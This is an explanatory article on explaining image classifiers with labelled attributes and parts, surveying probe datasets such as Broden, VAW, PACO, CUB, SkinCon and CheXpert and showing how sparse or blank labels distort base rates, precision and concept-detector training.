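# Explaining image classifiers with labelled attributes and parts, and what can be concluded when the labels are sparse

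## What attribute and part labels are, and how they are used to explain a model

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as types of room or species of bird. Most classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a given picture was classified as "bedroom". Concept-based explanation uses a second collection of images, in which people or machines have marked things that have ordinary names, such as a bed, a wheel, a red wing or a wooden surface. Analysts use those names to describe what the classifier has learned and why it gives the outputs it does.

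*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical example, in which a scene classifier's output of "bedroom" for a photograph is explained by a list of 37 objects, each with a weight. Bed has by far the largest weight, at +4.2. Sky has +1.3, windowpane +0.8, television −0.9, sofa −1.3 and coffee table −1.5. Each object is labelled as present or absent in the image, and its weight is added to the bedroom score if it is present. A photograph with a bed, a windowpane, a cushion, a ceiling, a curtain and a wall scores 4.2 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 5.1. Replacing the bed, windowpane and curtain with a sofa, a coffee table and a television lowers the total to −3.3. Every other class has its own list of weights, and the class with the highest total is the explanation's prediction of the classifier's output.

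Ramaswamy and colleagues got these weights from the classifier's outputs rather than its internals. They ran it on labelled images and fitted the weights that best reproduced those outputs from the object labels alone. The weights therefore depend on the images as well as the classifier. Sky is an unlikely sign of a bedroom, so its weight of +1.3 may owe more to which photographs were in the collection than to anything the classifier computes.

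### Basic terms

An attribute is a describable visual property of an object or scene, such as a colour, material, shape or texture. Parikh and Grauman (2011) put the emphasis on two conditions: the property is observable in the image, and people have a name for it. A part is a named component of an object, such as a beak or a wheel, and an annotator can mark its place with a point, a box or an outline. Concept is the wider word, and covers any labelled item that an explanation uses: attributes, parts, whole objects, scenes and textures. (Many authors are looser and call wheels, floors and sky attributes too.)

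The vocabulary is the list of all concepts labelled in an image set. An analyst explains a trained model by running it on a set of concept-labelled images, called the probe dataset. This is usually not the model's training data, which rarely has concept labels.

### The label table

Concept labels form a table with a row for each image and a column for each concept. Every cell has one of three values: present, absent or blank. A blank label means that nobody recorded either presence or absence. Pham, Kafle and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Predict Visual Attributes in the Wild*, code the three values as 1, 0 and −1, with a row for each object instead of each image. An invented set of five images and four concepts might look like this:

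| Image | bed | wheel | wooden | striped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | present | absent | present | blank |
| Hotel room | present | blank | blank | present |
| Street | absent | present | blank | blank |
| Garage | blank | present | blank | blank |
| Kitchen | absent | blank | present | blank |

Label density is the share of cells that have a recorded label. Ten of the 20 cells have one, so the overall density is 50%, but it ranges from 80% for "bed" to 20% for "striped".

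The base rate of a concept is the share of images in which it is present, and blank labels make it uncertain. Two of the five images are labelled as having a bed and one has a blank for "bed", so the true base rate is either 40% or 60%. "Wooden" has two present labels and three blanks, so its base rate could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. Counting blanks as absent gives 40% for both concepts, while dropping them gives 50% for "bed" and 100% for "wooden". Base rates also vary between real datasets for reasons unrelated to blanks. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that dogs appear in 12.0% of the images in one common probe dataset and 0.5% in another.

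The labels above are image-level labels, which each describe one image. The alternative is a class-level label, which applies to every image of a class. ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), better known as Animals with Attributes, has 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal and one row of 85 attribute values for each kind. Applying those 4,250 values to every image of each kind fills about 2.6 million image-attribute cells, so the density is nominally 100%. However, the values record what people associate with each animal, and a photograph may not show a feature listed for its animal.

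### Features, units and linear classifiers

Most of the classifiers in this work are convolutional networks, which pass an image through a series of layers. Each layer is made up of channels, also called units, and each unit applies one small learned filter at every position in the layer's input. A unit's responses over the image form a map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where the filter matches the input well. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, has 256 units in its last convolutional layer.

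Many networks then average each map to a single number. The list of these numbers is the image's feature vector, also called its features, and the network computes its class scores from them.

That last step is usually a linear classifier. For each class, it multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the products and a constant, then it picks the class with the highest total. The bedroom list is also a linear classifier, but its inputs are concept labels instead of the network's features. Analysts also train linear classifiers to detect a concept from features. To detect beds, for example, they fit weights that separate the features of images with beds from those of images without. Those weights define a direction in the space of features, and images further along it are more likely to contain a bed. To keep concept lists short, analysts often add an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute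 size of the weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero.

### Three uses of the labels

The most direct use of the labels is to name units inside the network. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compares the regions where a unit responds most strongly with the regions labelled for each concept. It names the unit after the concept with the best overlap, provided the overlap passes a threshold. The strongest responses of a unit named "wheel" therefore match labelled wheels better than any other concept in the vocabulary. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit that responds cleanly to a concept outside the vocabulary will still score badly. The name also leaves open whether the unit has any influence on the final output.

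Analysts can instead ignore the network's interior and try to reproduce its predictions from the labels, as in the bedroom example. *ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) did this for a network that sorts scenes into indoor and outdoor. The fit kept six of the 112 available concepts: sky (+2.14), tree (+1.44) and building (+0.87) for outdoors, and floor (−1.59), wall (−1.32) and ceiling (−0.61) for indoors. Predictions from these six matched 95.7% of the network's outputs. A linear classifier with access to the network's own features matched 97.7% on the same kind of images, so the six labels left little unexplained. This is good evidence that someone who knows the six labels can predict the output, but much weaker evidence that the network computes whether a floor is present.

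Labels can also be used to build the classifier itself. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of concepts from the image and then predicts the class from those predictions alone (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, *Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2020). One model in that paper grades arthritis from knee x-rays using concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. For each concept the model outputs a concept score, a number for how strongly the concept is present. A radiologist who disagrees with the bone-spur score can overwrite it and see whether the grade changes. This use needs more labels than the other two. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), a survey, notes that the training data must have concept labels as well as class labels, and *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still lists the cost of labelling every image as a main obstacle. Newer variants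 avoid human annotation, but according to *AnyBottle* (2026) they typically use very large vocabularies that are harder to inspect.

In a bottleneck model, the output depends on the concept scores by design. This does not guarantee grounding, the property that a score depends on the image evidence a person would use for that concept. For example, a "bone spur" score might respond to something else in the x-ray that tends to accompany bone spurs. The design also allows leakage, where the scores carry information about the class beyond what the named concepts express.

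### Correlation with a concept and dependence on it

Suppose that a classifier responds only to pillows, and that beds and pillows always appear together in the probe dataset. If the vocabulary includes "bed" but not "pillow", the fit will put the weight on "bed", and the explanation will match the outputs perfectly. But removing the beds from the photographs and leaving the pillows would not change the outputs. The outputs correlate with beds but do not depend on them, and even perfect agreement on the unedited images could not reveal this.

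Something similar happens with real labels. In *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009) trained attribute classifiers on images where the labels "wheel" and "metallic" had a correlation of 0.71. They then ran the classifiers on a second set of images, which included horse-drawn carriages and where the correlation was only 0.17. The predictions for the two attributes still had a correlation of 0.56, because the "wheel" classifier was, to a fair degree, detecting metal. When they restricted it to features that could distinguish cars with visible wheels from cars without them, and likewise for other vehicles, the correlation between predictions fell to 0.28, which was still above the 0.17 between the labels.

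Testing for dependence requires changing something and measuring the effect. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) uses an image generator to edit one attribute at a time, for instance by adding a beard to a face, and averages the classifier's scores over the edited images to rank the attributes. This comes closer to answering the question people usually have in mind, but only if the edit changes nothing except the intended attribute. If the generator also adds wrinkles, their effect will be attributed to the beard. Overwriting a score in a bottleneck model avoids such unintended edits, but Koh and colleagues stress that it changes the concept inside the model and not in reality. Correcting a score for swelling could improve the predicted arthritis grade even if swelling has no causal role in arthritis.

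Heatmaps, the more familiar kind of explanation, colour the regions of an image that most influenced the output, but they don't show which property of a region mattered. *Explaining with Counter Visual Attributes and Examples* (Gulshad, 2020) shows a photograph of a red-winged blackbird that a network classified correctly, and the same photograph after a small perturbation changed the output to "red-faced cormorant". The two heatmaps look much alike, but the attribute score for "orange wing" falls and the score for "red head" rises. These scores come from a separate mapping trained on class-level attributes, so the extra detail is only as good as that mapping. Heatmaps need no concept labels, which is their great practical advantage. Each heatmap describes one image, whereas a list like the bedroom one applies to a whole class.

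### Where attribute labels came from

Researchers first collected attribute labels to recognise objects, not to explain models. *Learning Visual Attributes*, by Ferrari and Zisserman, modelled qualities such as "red" and "striped", and two papers in 2009 then made attributes central to object recognition. Farhadi and colleagues wanted a system that could describe an object it could not name ("furry with four legs") or point out what was odd about a familiar one, and they paid online workers to label 64 attributes covering shape, part and material. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, wanted to recognise animals for which the system had no training images. Attribute predictors learned from some species also worked on others, so a description in terms of 85 attributes could replace photographs of a new animal.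 Both systems predicted attributes first and classes second, much as a bottleneck model does. Networks trained directly from pixels to classes soon became more accurate than these designs. According to Koh and colleagues, the idea later re-emerged in tools for particular tasks, such as diagnosing retinal disease and answering questions about images.

### Ways in which labels can be sparse

"Sparse" can describe at least five different defects of the label table, and a collection may have one without the others.

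- The vocabulary may contain few concepts, so that the table lacks columns. This is the missing "pillow". Label density does not register it, since a table with four columns can be completely full.
- A concept may have few images. If only 12 images show a spatulate bill, one wrong label is 8% of the positive evidence. Analysts often discard such concepts, which turns this defect into the previous one: the 112 concepts in *ELUDE* were those that occurred in at least 150 training images.
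- Each image may have few labels. Pham and colleagues recorded an average of 3.56 labels per object from a list of 620 attributes, a density of about 0.6%, and theirs was a dense collection by the standards of general-purpose attribute data. *Vision-language Assisted Attribute Learning* (2023) observes that missing labels typically outnumber recorded ones.
- There may be no recorded negatives. In the five-image table, "wooden" has two present labels and no absent ones, so nothing in its column distinguishes a concept that is everywhere from one that annotators mentioned only when they noticed it.
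- Coverage may be uneven across classes. In a harder version of the *ELUDE* experiment, with 16 categories of scene, the labelled concepts reproduced 99.0% of the network's "home or hotel" outputs and none of its "indoor transport" outputs. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the surplus of home and hotel images in the probe dataset is part of the reason.

Machine labelling changes how much work each label takes, but it does not by itself give every image a label for every concept. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) uses a model to mark a concept as present or absent on a grid of 25 images, then repeats this for the next concept with separately selected images. As a result, some images have labels for several concepts and others have none.

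## Choosing a labelled image set: what the main ones record and leave out

Filling a label table completely takes one judgement for every image and every concept, so the number of judgements grows in proportion to the number of concepts. According to *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026), a task with m concepts needs m times the annotation budget. Having several people check each cell multiplies the number of judgements again.

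Labelling every attribute of every object soon becomes impractical. Visual Attributes in the Wild (VAW), the collection by Pham and colleagues, has 260,895 objects and 620 attributes, so a full table would have 161.8 million cells. If each judgement took two seconds, filling it once would take about 90,000 hours. At the $6 to $8 an hour that workers could earn on Visual Genome, the older collection VAW draws on, that would cost between $540,000 and $720,000. Pham and colleagues judged exhaustive labelling prohibitively expensive and collected 927,679 labels, or about one for every 174 cells.

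Everyone who builds a labelled image set has to limit the labelling work somehow. How they limit it determines which labels are missing and which are unreliable, so an analyst choosing a probe dataset needs to know how it was made as well as how big it is.

### Visual Genome and VAW: labels that began as descriptions

For *Visual Genome*, Krishna, Zhu and colleagues (2016) asked online workers to describe 108,249 photographs from Flickr instead of labelling them. Each worker drew three boxes on a photograph and wrote a phrase about each, such as "yellow fire hydrant". The next worker added three different phrases, and this continued until the photograph had 50. Other workers then extracted the objects and their attributes from each phrase, so that "yellow" became an attribute of the hydrant. Three people voted on each attribute, and it stayed if at least two thought it correct.

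The vote removes false labels but cannot add missing ones. If nobody called the hydrant yellow, it has no colour in the data, and no worker recorded that an object was *not* yellow. Only about 45% of objects have any attribute. The software also rejected phrases that were too similar to the 100 most common ones in the whole collection, to limit repetition of phrases like "sky is blue". This made the descriptions more varied but excluded some of the most ordinary facts, so an analyst who counted blanks as absent would find fewer blue skies than the photographs contain.

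Workers could use any words they liked, so the vocabulary is large. Krishna and colleagues counted 13,041 different attributes in the first release. Pham and colleagues later counted 68,111, probably because of later additions and different ways of merging similar wordings. By the later count, the collection has 3.8 million objects with an average of 0.73 attribute labels each, so only about 0.001% of the possible object-attribute pairs are labelled (0.73 / 68,111). The average attribute has only about 41 labels. Many attributes, such as "standing", describe what an object is doing rather than how it looks.

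Pham and colleagues created VAW to try to fix this. They built its table in three steps from two cleaned-up datasets derived from Visual Genome.

1. They kept attributes that occurred in more than 15 phrases written to pick out particular objects, and removed ambiguous ones by hand, which left 620. These phrases also gave them some negatives. If a phrase picked out one object in an image as "red", the objects it did not pick out received a negative label for "red". This step produced 220,049 positive labels and 21,799 negative ones.
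2. They listed every combination of attribute and object with at least one positive label, such as "wooden" with "chair", and collected more labels until each combination had at least 50. This added 156,690 positives and 455,151 negatives.
3. For rare attributes, they used a dictionary of word relations to find other objects that might have them. "Playing", for instance, could extend from "child" to "man" and "woman". Annotators then checked randomly chosen images, adding 16,239 positives and 57,751 negatives.

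The dataset has 392,978 positive and 534,701 negative labels, an average of 3.56 per object out of a possible 620. This density of 0.6% is still very low, but it is more than 500 times that of Visual Genome, mostly because the vocabulary is much shorter.

The share of positive labels was 91% in the first step, 26% in the second and 22% in the third. People who describe a picture mention what is there, whereas people who answer yes-or-no questions about an attribute mostly answer no. The overall share of 42% therefore depends on how much of each kind of labelling Pham and colleagues collected, and is not a base rate. The test images have 7.03 labels per object, compared with 3.02 for the training images, so they are better for probing a model.

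### CUB and PACO: fixed lists of attributes and parts

A fixed list of attributes lets annotators record which ones are absent as well as which are present. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (CUB), by Wah, Branson and colleagues, describes a set of 11,788 Flickr photographs of 200 bird species. Its attribute list comes from an online tool for identifying birds and has 28 groups, such as belly colour and bill shape, with 312 possible answers in total, 15 of them for belly colour.

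Because the attributes are grouped, a worker answers 28 questions per image instead of 312, and about 330,000 answers fill a table of 3.7 million cells. The drawback is that most negatives are only implied. A worker who ticks "black" for the belly has not separately considered whether it is also slightly buff.

The labelling also needed fewer people because a single online worker labelled the attributes of each image, according to Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. The worker gave each label a certainty rating from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definitely), and about 55% of the image-concept pairs have the top rating. With no second opinion, obvious mistakes remained, including body and tail labels on a photograph that shows only the head. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Recognizing Part Attributes with Insufficient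 Data*, found the back and tail attributes so noisy that they left them out. They also note that most attributes have between a few dozen and a few hundred training images, which is not many for a property like "spotted breast" that occupies a small area of the picture.

The part labels had more checking than the attribute labels. Five workers marked the position and visibility of 15 parts in each image, and Wah and colleagues used the median position. This gives up to 884,000 marks, far more than the number of attribute questions. Each part is marked by a point with no outline, so researchers can test whether the region a model uses is near the bill, but not how much of the bill that region covers. Most work on concept bottleneck models uses a reduced version of the raw attribute table, with 112 class-level concepts.

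*PACO* (Ramanathan, Kalia and colleagues, 2023) labels the parts and attributes of everyday objects. Ramanathan and colleagues chose 75 kinds of object and found names for their parts by searching the web for diagrams with queries like "parts of a car". This gave 200 part names, or 456 counting the same part separately for each kind of object. Annotators outlined 641,000 parts in 77,000 photographs and video frames. The 55 attributes are 29 colours, 10 patterns and markings, 13 materials and 3 levels of reflectance. The researchers selected them through a user study of what people need to tell apart objects of the same kind.

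Checking every object would have cost too much. In each photograph, Ramanathan and colleagues therefore picked one medium or large object of each kind at random, and annotators checked all 55 attributes on that object and its visible parts. In the photographic half of the collection, 74,400 of 274,000 outlined objects have a complete row of attributes, or about 27%, and the others have nothing. (They treated the video half differently, and labelled every object that was clear enough.)

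Blanks in PACO are much easier to interpret than those in Visual Genome, because they nearly always mean that nobody looked at the object, rather than that someone looked and recorded nothing. The choice of objects was random, but it excluded small ones and was more likely to include a lone cup than any given cup among ten.

Ramanathan and colleagues compare PACO's 23.4 attributes per image with 3.6 for VAW, which overstates the difference because 3.6 is VAW's average per *object*. VAW has 12.8 recorded labels per image, 5.4 of them positive, so PACO is still clearly more densely labelled. After several rounds of correction, PACO's attribute labels matched experts' answers just over 85% of the time. The number of examples per part is very uneven, with more than 6,500 outlined book covers and fewer than five kettle cables.

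### Broden: several collections in one table

Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into Broden, the "broadly and densely labeled dataset" that they used to name units. *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) gives Broden's size as 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. Bau and colleagues combined synonyms and dropped positions from the labels, so "left front cat leg" became "cat" and "leg". Broden has one "leg" concept for cats and everything else, where PACO would have separate ones. A unit that responds only to animal legs could score badly for "leg" in Broden because the concept also includes table legs.

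The table below shows the support for each type of concept. The last column gives the total count of images across all concepts of that type, which is the product of the first two numbers.

| Type | Concepts | Average images per concept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | 651,750 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | 54,496 |
| Part | 234 | 854 | 199,836 |
| Object | 584 | 491 | 286,744 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | 6,580 |
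| Scene | 468 | 38 | 17,784 |

The 11 colours account for 54% of the grand total, and the 468 scenes for 1.5%. The average colour has about 1,560 times as many images as the average scene. These averages also hide a long tail of concepts with few images, since Bau and colleagues kept any concept with at least ten. The types add up to 1,376 concepts, not 1,197, probably because some words belong to more than one type.

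The colour labels cover so many images because a program produced them. It assigned every pixel to one of 11 common colour names, following an earlier study of how people perceive colours. The average colour occurs in about 94% of the images, so knowing that an image contains some grey barely distinguishes it from the others. Colour labels help only when the analyst uses their positions, and even then they describe pixels rather than objects, so a white wall in evening light may well be labelled orange.

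Some images in Broden lack whole types of label. All the material labels come from one source collection and all the texture labels from another, so a street photograph from a third may have dozens of outlined objects but no material labels. Bau and colleagues therefore scored a concept only on images with at least one label of the same type. Objects, parts and materials have outlines, but a scene or texture label covers the whole image, so it is impossible to tell from a "striped" label whether a unit responds to the stripes or to something beside them.

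### SkinCon and CheXpert: labels that need a clinician

Medical concepts are expensive to label because few people are qualified to do it. Daneshjou and colleagues had two dermatologists choose 48 terms that doctors use to describe skin, such as "plaque", "scale" and "ulcer". One dermatologist then marked which terms applied to each of 3,230 photographs from online atlases. Another 656 photographs were also labelled with these terms. They came from a second collection, in which biopsies had confirmed every diagnosis.

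In the first quality check, a second dermatologist reviewed 323 images and agreed with 1,056 of 1,082 labels (97.6%). This check could reveal wrong labels but not missing ones, because the reviewer saw only the terms that the first dermatologist had ticked. In a further check, other dermatologists labelled 956 images from scratch and agreed 94% of the time. If that figure counts all 48 terms, it is only slightly higher than the agreement expected from somebody who ticked nothing. The images in the first check had an average of 3.35 ticked terms, so that person would agree on about 93% of the cells.

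Labellers may disagree about which term applies because some terms depend on size, which often can't be judged reliably from a photograph. A flat mark, for example, is a "macule" if it is less than 1 cm across and a "patch" if it is larger.

Only 22 of the 48 terms apply to at least 50 of the 3,230 images. Erythema (redness) applies to 2,139, while six terms apply to five each. Daneshjou and colleagues chose 50 as their cut-off because, when they trained linear classifiers to detect each term from an older skin classifier's features, accuracy stopped improving at around 50 images per term. The number will vary between models and concepts, but it is a useful first test of a vocabulary, and the average scene in Broden falls below it. Some terms also appear in the first half of SkinCon but not the second. "Pustule" has 103 images in the first and none in the second, so nobody can use the second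 half to check whether a pustule detector still works.

A collection can also mislead because of the images it lacks. Daneshjou and colleagues built a bottleneck model from the 22 terms, and it gave "scar" a weight of −0.71, which counts towards a benign diagnosis. But recurrent skin cancers often appear near the scar from an earlier operation. The team suspects that the photographs included few such cases, a gap that better labels for "scar" would not have filled.

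*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) labels 224,316 chest X-rays, most of them without anyone looking at the image again. Radiologists had already written a report for each examination, and a program searched the summary of each report for phrases that matched 14 observations, such as an enlarged heart, a fracture or fluid around the lungs. It then applied rules to decide whether the report affirmed the observation, denied it or left it uncertain. If the report did not mention an observation, the label stayed blank. For one sample report, the program produced two positive labels, four negative, one uncertain and seven blank.

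The published summary of the data has no separate category for blanks. For every observation, Irvin and colleagues list the percentages of positive, uncertain and negative examinations, and these add up to 100%. An enlarged heart, for example, is marked positive in 12.3% of examinations, uncertain in 3.5% and negative in 84.2%. The negatives must therefore include all the reports that never mentioned the heart, so the figures don't show how often a radiologist ruled out an enlarged heart.

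Irvin and colleagues tested the program on 1,000 reports that two radiologists had annotated. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were correct with the share of correct labels that it found, was 0.95 for detecting mentions, 0.90 for denials and 0.77 for uncertainty. These scores show that the program read the reports well, but they don't cover what a radiologist saw and chose not to write down.

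Radiologists labelled the X-rays directly for two smaller sets, of 200 and 500 examinations. These sets are much safer for testing an explanation, but they may include few cases of pneumonia. Reports affirm it in 2.4% of the training examinations, and at that rate the set of 500 would include about 12 cases.

### The sets that bottleneck research relies on

Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020 and listed the ten collections that appear most often. They also noted whether each had noisy labels, missing labels or concepts that depend on personal judgement.

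| Collection | Content | Papers | Noisy | Missing | Subjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | birds | 72 | yes | yes | yes |
| AwA2 | animals | 22 | yes | yes | no |
| CelebA | faces | 21 | yes | no | yes |
| SkinCon | skin disease | 15 | yes | no | yes |
| Derm7pt | skin lesions | 10 | no | no | yes |
| CheXpert | chest X-rays | 7 | yes | yes | yes |
| OAI | knee X-rays | 6 | not checked | yes | no |
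| PH2 | skin lesions | 4 | no | no | yes |
| CEBaB | restaurant reviews (text) | 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| DTD | textures | 4 | no | no | yes |

CUB appears in 59% of the papers, so much of what researchers believe about these models rests on bird photographs that were each labelled by one person. Each of the ten has at least one of the three problems. Some labels are also missing for reasons that are far from random. Daneshjou and colleagues note that OAI, the source of the arthritis example, has detailed labels only for knees above a certain severity, so whether a label is missing depends on the severity that the model is supposed to grade.

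Skirzyński and colleagues add that nobody designed these collections for training models on concepts. It is usually unclear which concepts matter for the task and whether the list is complete. For five of the ten, including CUB and CelebA, they see no practical reason to correct a concept; few people, for example, need to correct a wing colour to improve a decision. This criticism is fair for research that promises better decisions, but it matters less to someone who only wants to study how a model works.

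Broden, Visual Genome, VAW and PACO are missing from the list, probably because bottleneck models need class labels as well. These datasets are still useful for explaining an existing model.

### Matching the set to the question

The first consideration is which concepts an image set labels, because an explanation can only use labelled concepts. The choice then depends on whether the analyst needs labels that record when a concept is absent, which are necessary for estimating base rates and training concept detectors, and whether the analyst wants to know where in the image the model responds.

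Closeness to the model's training images is harder to judge. Images very different from the training data may bring out behaviour that the model never shows in normal use, and the explanation can change with the choice of images. But images the model has already seen may make it look more reliable than it is. Caltech warns on the download page for CUB that the dataset's photographs overlap with ImageNet, the collection on which many networks are first trained. The classifier that Daneshjou and colleagues studied with SkinCon had trained on some of the atlas photographs, so they tested their explanations only on the 656 images from the second collection.

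| Question | Set | Vocabulary | Density | Negatives | Location marks | Closeness to training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which everyday concept does a unit match? | Broden | 1,197 concepts of six types | high within a type, blank for types the source lacks | implied within a labelled type | outlines, except scenes and textures | near general scene and object classifiers |
| Which words do people use for such images? | Visual Genome | 68,111 attributes | 0.001% | none | boxes | near models trained on Flickr photographs |
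| Does a model register an attribute across many kinds of object? | VAW | 620 attributes | 0.6% | 534,701 recorded | outlines for 92% of objects | same photographs as Visual Genome |
| Does the colour or material of a part matter? | PACO | 456 object parts, 55 attributes | complete on chosen objects, 27% of those in photographs | yes, on chosen objects | outlines of objects and parts | everyday photographs and video frames |
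| What separates very similar classes? | CUB (raw) | 312 attributes | nominally complete, 55% at top certainty | mostly implied | 15 points per bird | overlaps with ImageNet |
| Does a skin classifier use clinical signs? | SkinCon | 48 terms, 22 with 50 or more images | nominally complete | implied by unticked terms | none | check for overlap with the atlas photographs |
| Does a chest X-ray model follow known findings? | CheXpert | 14 observations | depends on what each report mentions | only where a report denies a finding | none | one hospital, 2002 to 2017 |

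## Deciding what a blank label means: absent, not visible or never checked

Large label tables are mostly blank, but software has to store some value in every cell. Many programs store 1 for a concept that is present and 0 for everything else, so they record blanks as absences before the analyst has decided what the blanks mean. How much harm this does depends on why the cells are blank.

### Why nobody recorded a label

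A blank label often means that nobody checked, as with the attributes of most objects in PACO's photographs. If nobody checked a cup's attributes, a blank for "red" is not evidence either way about whether the cup is red.

In other cases somebody looked and could not tell. Skirzyński and colleagues give "not visible" in CUB as an example of a missing label. A bird photographed from behind may or may not have a yellow belly. If the analyst wants to know how many birds of a species have yellow bellies, this bird's belly colour is unknown. But if the analyst wants to know what in the picture led to the classifier's output, it is reasonable to count the yellow belly as absent, because the picture doesn't show one.

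PACO's part labels do not distinguish hidden parts from parts that an object lacks. Ramanathan and colleagues gave annotators a list of the parts each kind of object might have and asked them to outline the visible ones. A mug with no outlined handle may have a handle on the far side or no handle at all. Annotators also rejected objects that were too blurred, low in resolution or well hidden. About 65,000 of the 274,000 objects in the photographs have no part outlines.

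Blanks also arise when people choose what to mention, as in CheXpert's radiology reports and Visual Genome's descriptions. Few people bother to write that a lawn is green, so "green" will be blank for many green lawns. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) studied this habit in photo tags and captions. It trained classifiers on noisy tags while modelling "what's in the image" separately from "what's worth saying", which in some cases doubled the performance of earlier methods. This worked because people's omissions follow patterns, so it is unsafe to treat them as random.

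### When the checked images are a random sample

Suppose 300 of 1,000 images show an attribute, and annotators check a random 200, leaving the other 800 blank. They will find the attribute in about 60 and record its absence in about 140. The checked images give the correct base rate, 60 / 200 = 30%, with a margin of error of about six points. Counting blanks as absent gives 60 / 1,000 = 6%.

Now suppose that a detector for this attribute fires on 300 of the 1,000 images, and 270 of these detections are correct. Its precision, the share of its detections that are correct, is 90%. About 60 of the 300 detections fall on checked images, and 54 of those images are labelled "present", so precision on the checked images alone is 54 / 60 = 90%. Counting blanks as absent lowers it to 54 / 300 = 18%, because the 216 correct detections on unchecked images count as mistakes. Even a perfect detector would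 score only 20%, the share of images that annotators checked.

Recall is how often the detector fires on images that have the attribute. True recall here is 270 / 300 = 90%, and the labels also give 54 / 60 = 90% however the analyst treats blanks, because the calculation uses only images labelled present. When a detector seems to have high recall but very low precision, it is worth checking the blanks before blaming the detector.

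The calculation would be different if, instead of checking a random 200 images, people had mentioned the attribute in 60 of the 300 images that show it. The column would have the same 60 present labels, but 940 blanks and no recorded absences. Counting blanks as absent would again give 6%, and dropping them would give 60 / 60 = 100%. The analyst could not recover the true 30% from the column alone, and would need to know how often people mention the attribute when it is there or have someone check a random sample.

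### When blanks depend on the class or the concept

Suppose two classes have 500 images each, and an attribute appears in half the images of both. Annotators check 80% of the first class and 10% of the second. They record the attribute in 200 images of the first class and 25 of the second, so counting blanks as absent gives base rates of 40% and 5%. This difference comes entirely from how many images were checked. An analyst who fitted weights to these labels would find that 89% of the images labelled present (200 of 225) belong to the first class, and would conclude that the attribute is strong evidence for that class.

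Dropping the blanks gives 200 / 400 and 25 / 50, which is 50% for both classes, although the second figure has a margin of error of about 13 points. This works only within each class. If the attribute appeared in 10% of the second class instead, the true rate over all 1,000 images would be 30%, but pooling the checked images would give 205 / 450, or 46%, because most of them come from the first class. The analyst has to calculate a rate for each class and then average the rates, weighted by the true class sizes.

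Some classes can have more blanks than others even when annotators are equally careful with all of them. Water hides the bellies of swimming ducks, for example, so belly colours are probably missing more often for ducks than for woodpeckers.

The choice of which images to check can guard against this. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* selects some images on which a unit responds and some on which it does not, and balances both groups across the classes so that no concept becomes tied to particular classes. The share of present labels among the selected images is still not a base rate, because which images the labelling model saw depended partly on the unit's response.

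Blanks are harder to handle when the chance of a blank depends on whether the concept is present. Suppose that labels are missing for 60% of the 300 images that show the attribute and for 20% of the 700 that do not, leaving 120 labels in the first group and 560 in the second. Dropping the blanks would then give a base rate of 120 / 680 = 18% instead of 30%, and a precision for the detector of 82% instead of 90%. These figures are better than those from counting blanks as absent, but they are still wrong, and collecting more labels in the same way would not improve them.

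The remedy is to have someone check a random sample of the blanks. In this example, 180 of the 320 blank images show the attribute, so a check of 50 would find it in about 28, or 56%, compared with 18% of the images that already had labels. A gap this large would show that the blanks are not random. Repeating the check within each class would show whether they also depend on the class.

Experiments on incomplete labels often assume that blanks are random. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* tests its method by keeping each label with a probability of 30%, 10% or 3%, or by keeping all the labels for a random 10% of the images. Both are good ways to study the effect of having fewer labels. When each label is kept independently at 10%, any two concepts are both labelled in only 1% of images, compared with 10% when all the labels for an image are kept together, so there is much less information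 about which concepts occur together. Neither approach shows how well a method would work on reports that mention only what their writers found notable.

### Training a concept detector on a table with blanks

A concept detector learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as its scores move away from the labels. The usual loss, binary cross-entropy, averages one term for each cell of the table. If s is the concept score, between 0 and 1, the terms are:

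- for a concept labelled present, −log(s)
- for a concept labelled absent, −log(1 − s)
- for a blank, −γ × log(1 − s)

The weight γ (gamma) sets how strongly the loss treats blank labels as absences. At 1, blanks count as much as recorded absences, and at 0 they are left out of the loss, which is called masking. Values in between make them weak negatives. Another option is to infer some absences from the existing labels, then mask the remaining blanks or treat them as weak negatives.

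| Treatment | Loss for a blank | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks as negatives | −log(1 − s) | almost every blank is a true absence |
| Masking | 0 | there are recorded absences, and the labelled cells are typical of the blank ones |
| Weak negatives | −γ × log(1 − s), with γ between 0 and 1 | most blanks are absences, and enough are not to justify a lower weight |
| Inferred negatives | −log(1 − s) where a recorded attribute rules this one out | the attributes really do exclude each other on the same object |

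Masking needs recorded absences. Without them, every term in the loss falls as scores rise, so a detector could reach a perfect loss by giving every image a score of 1. *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* (Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2021) rules out masking for this reason when every recorded label is positive. The same objection would apply to Visual Genome.

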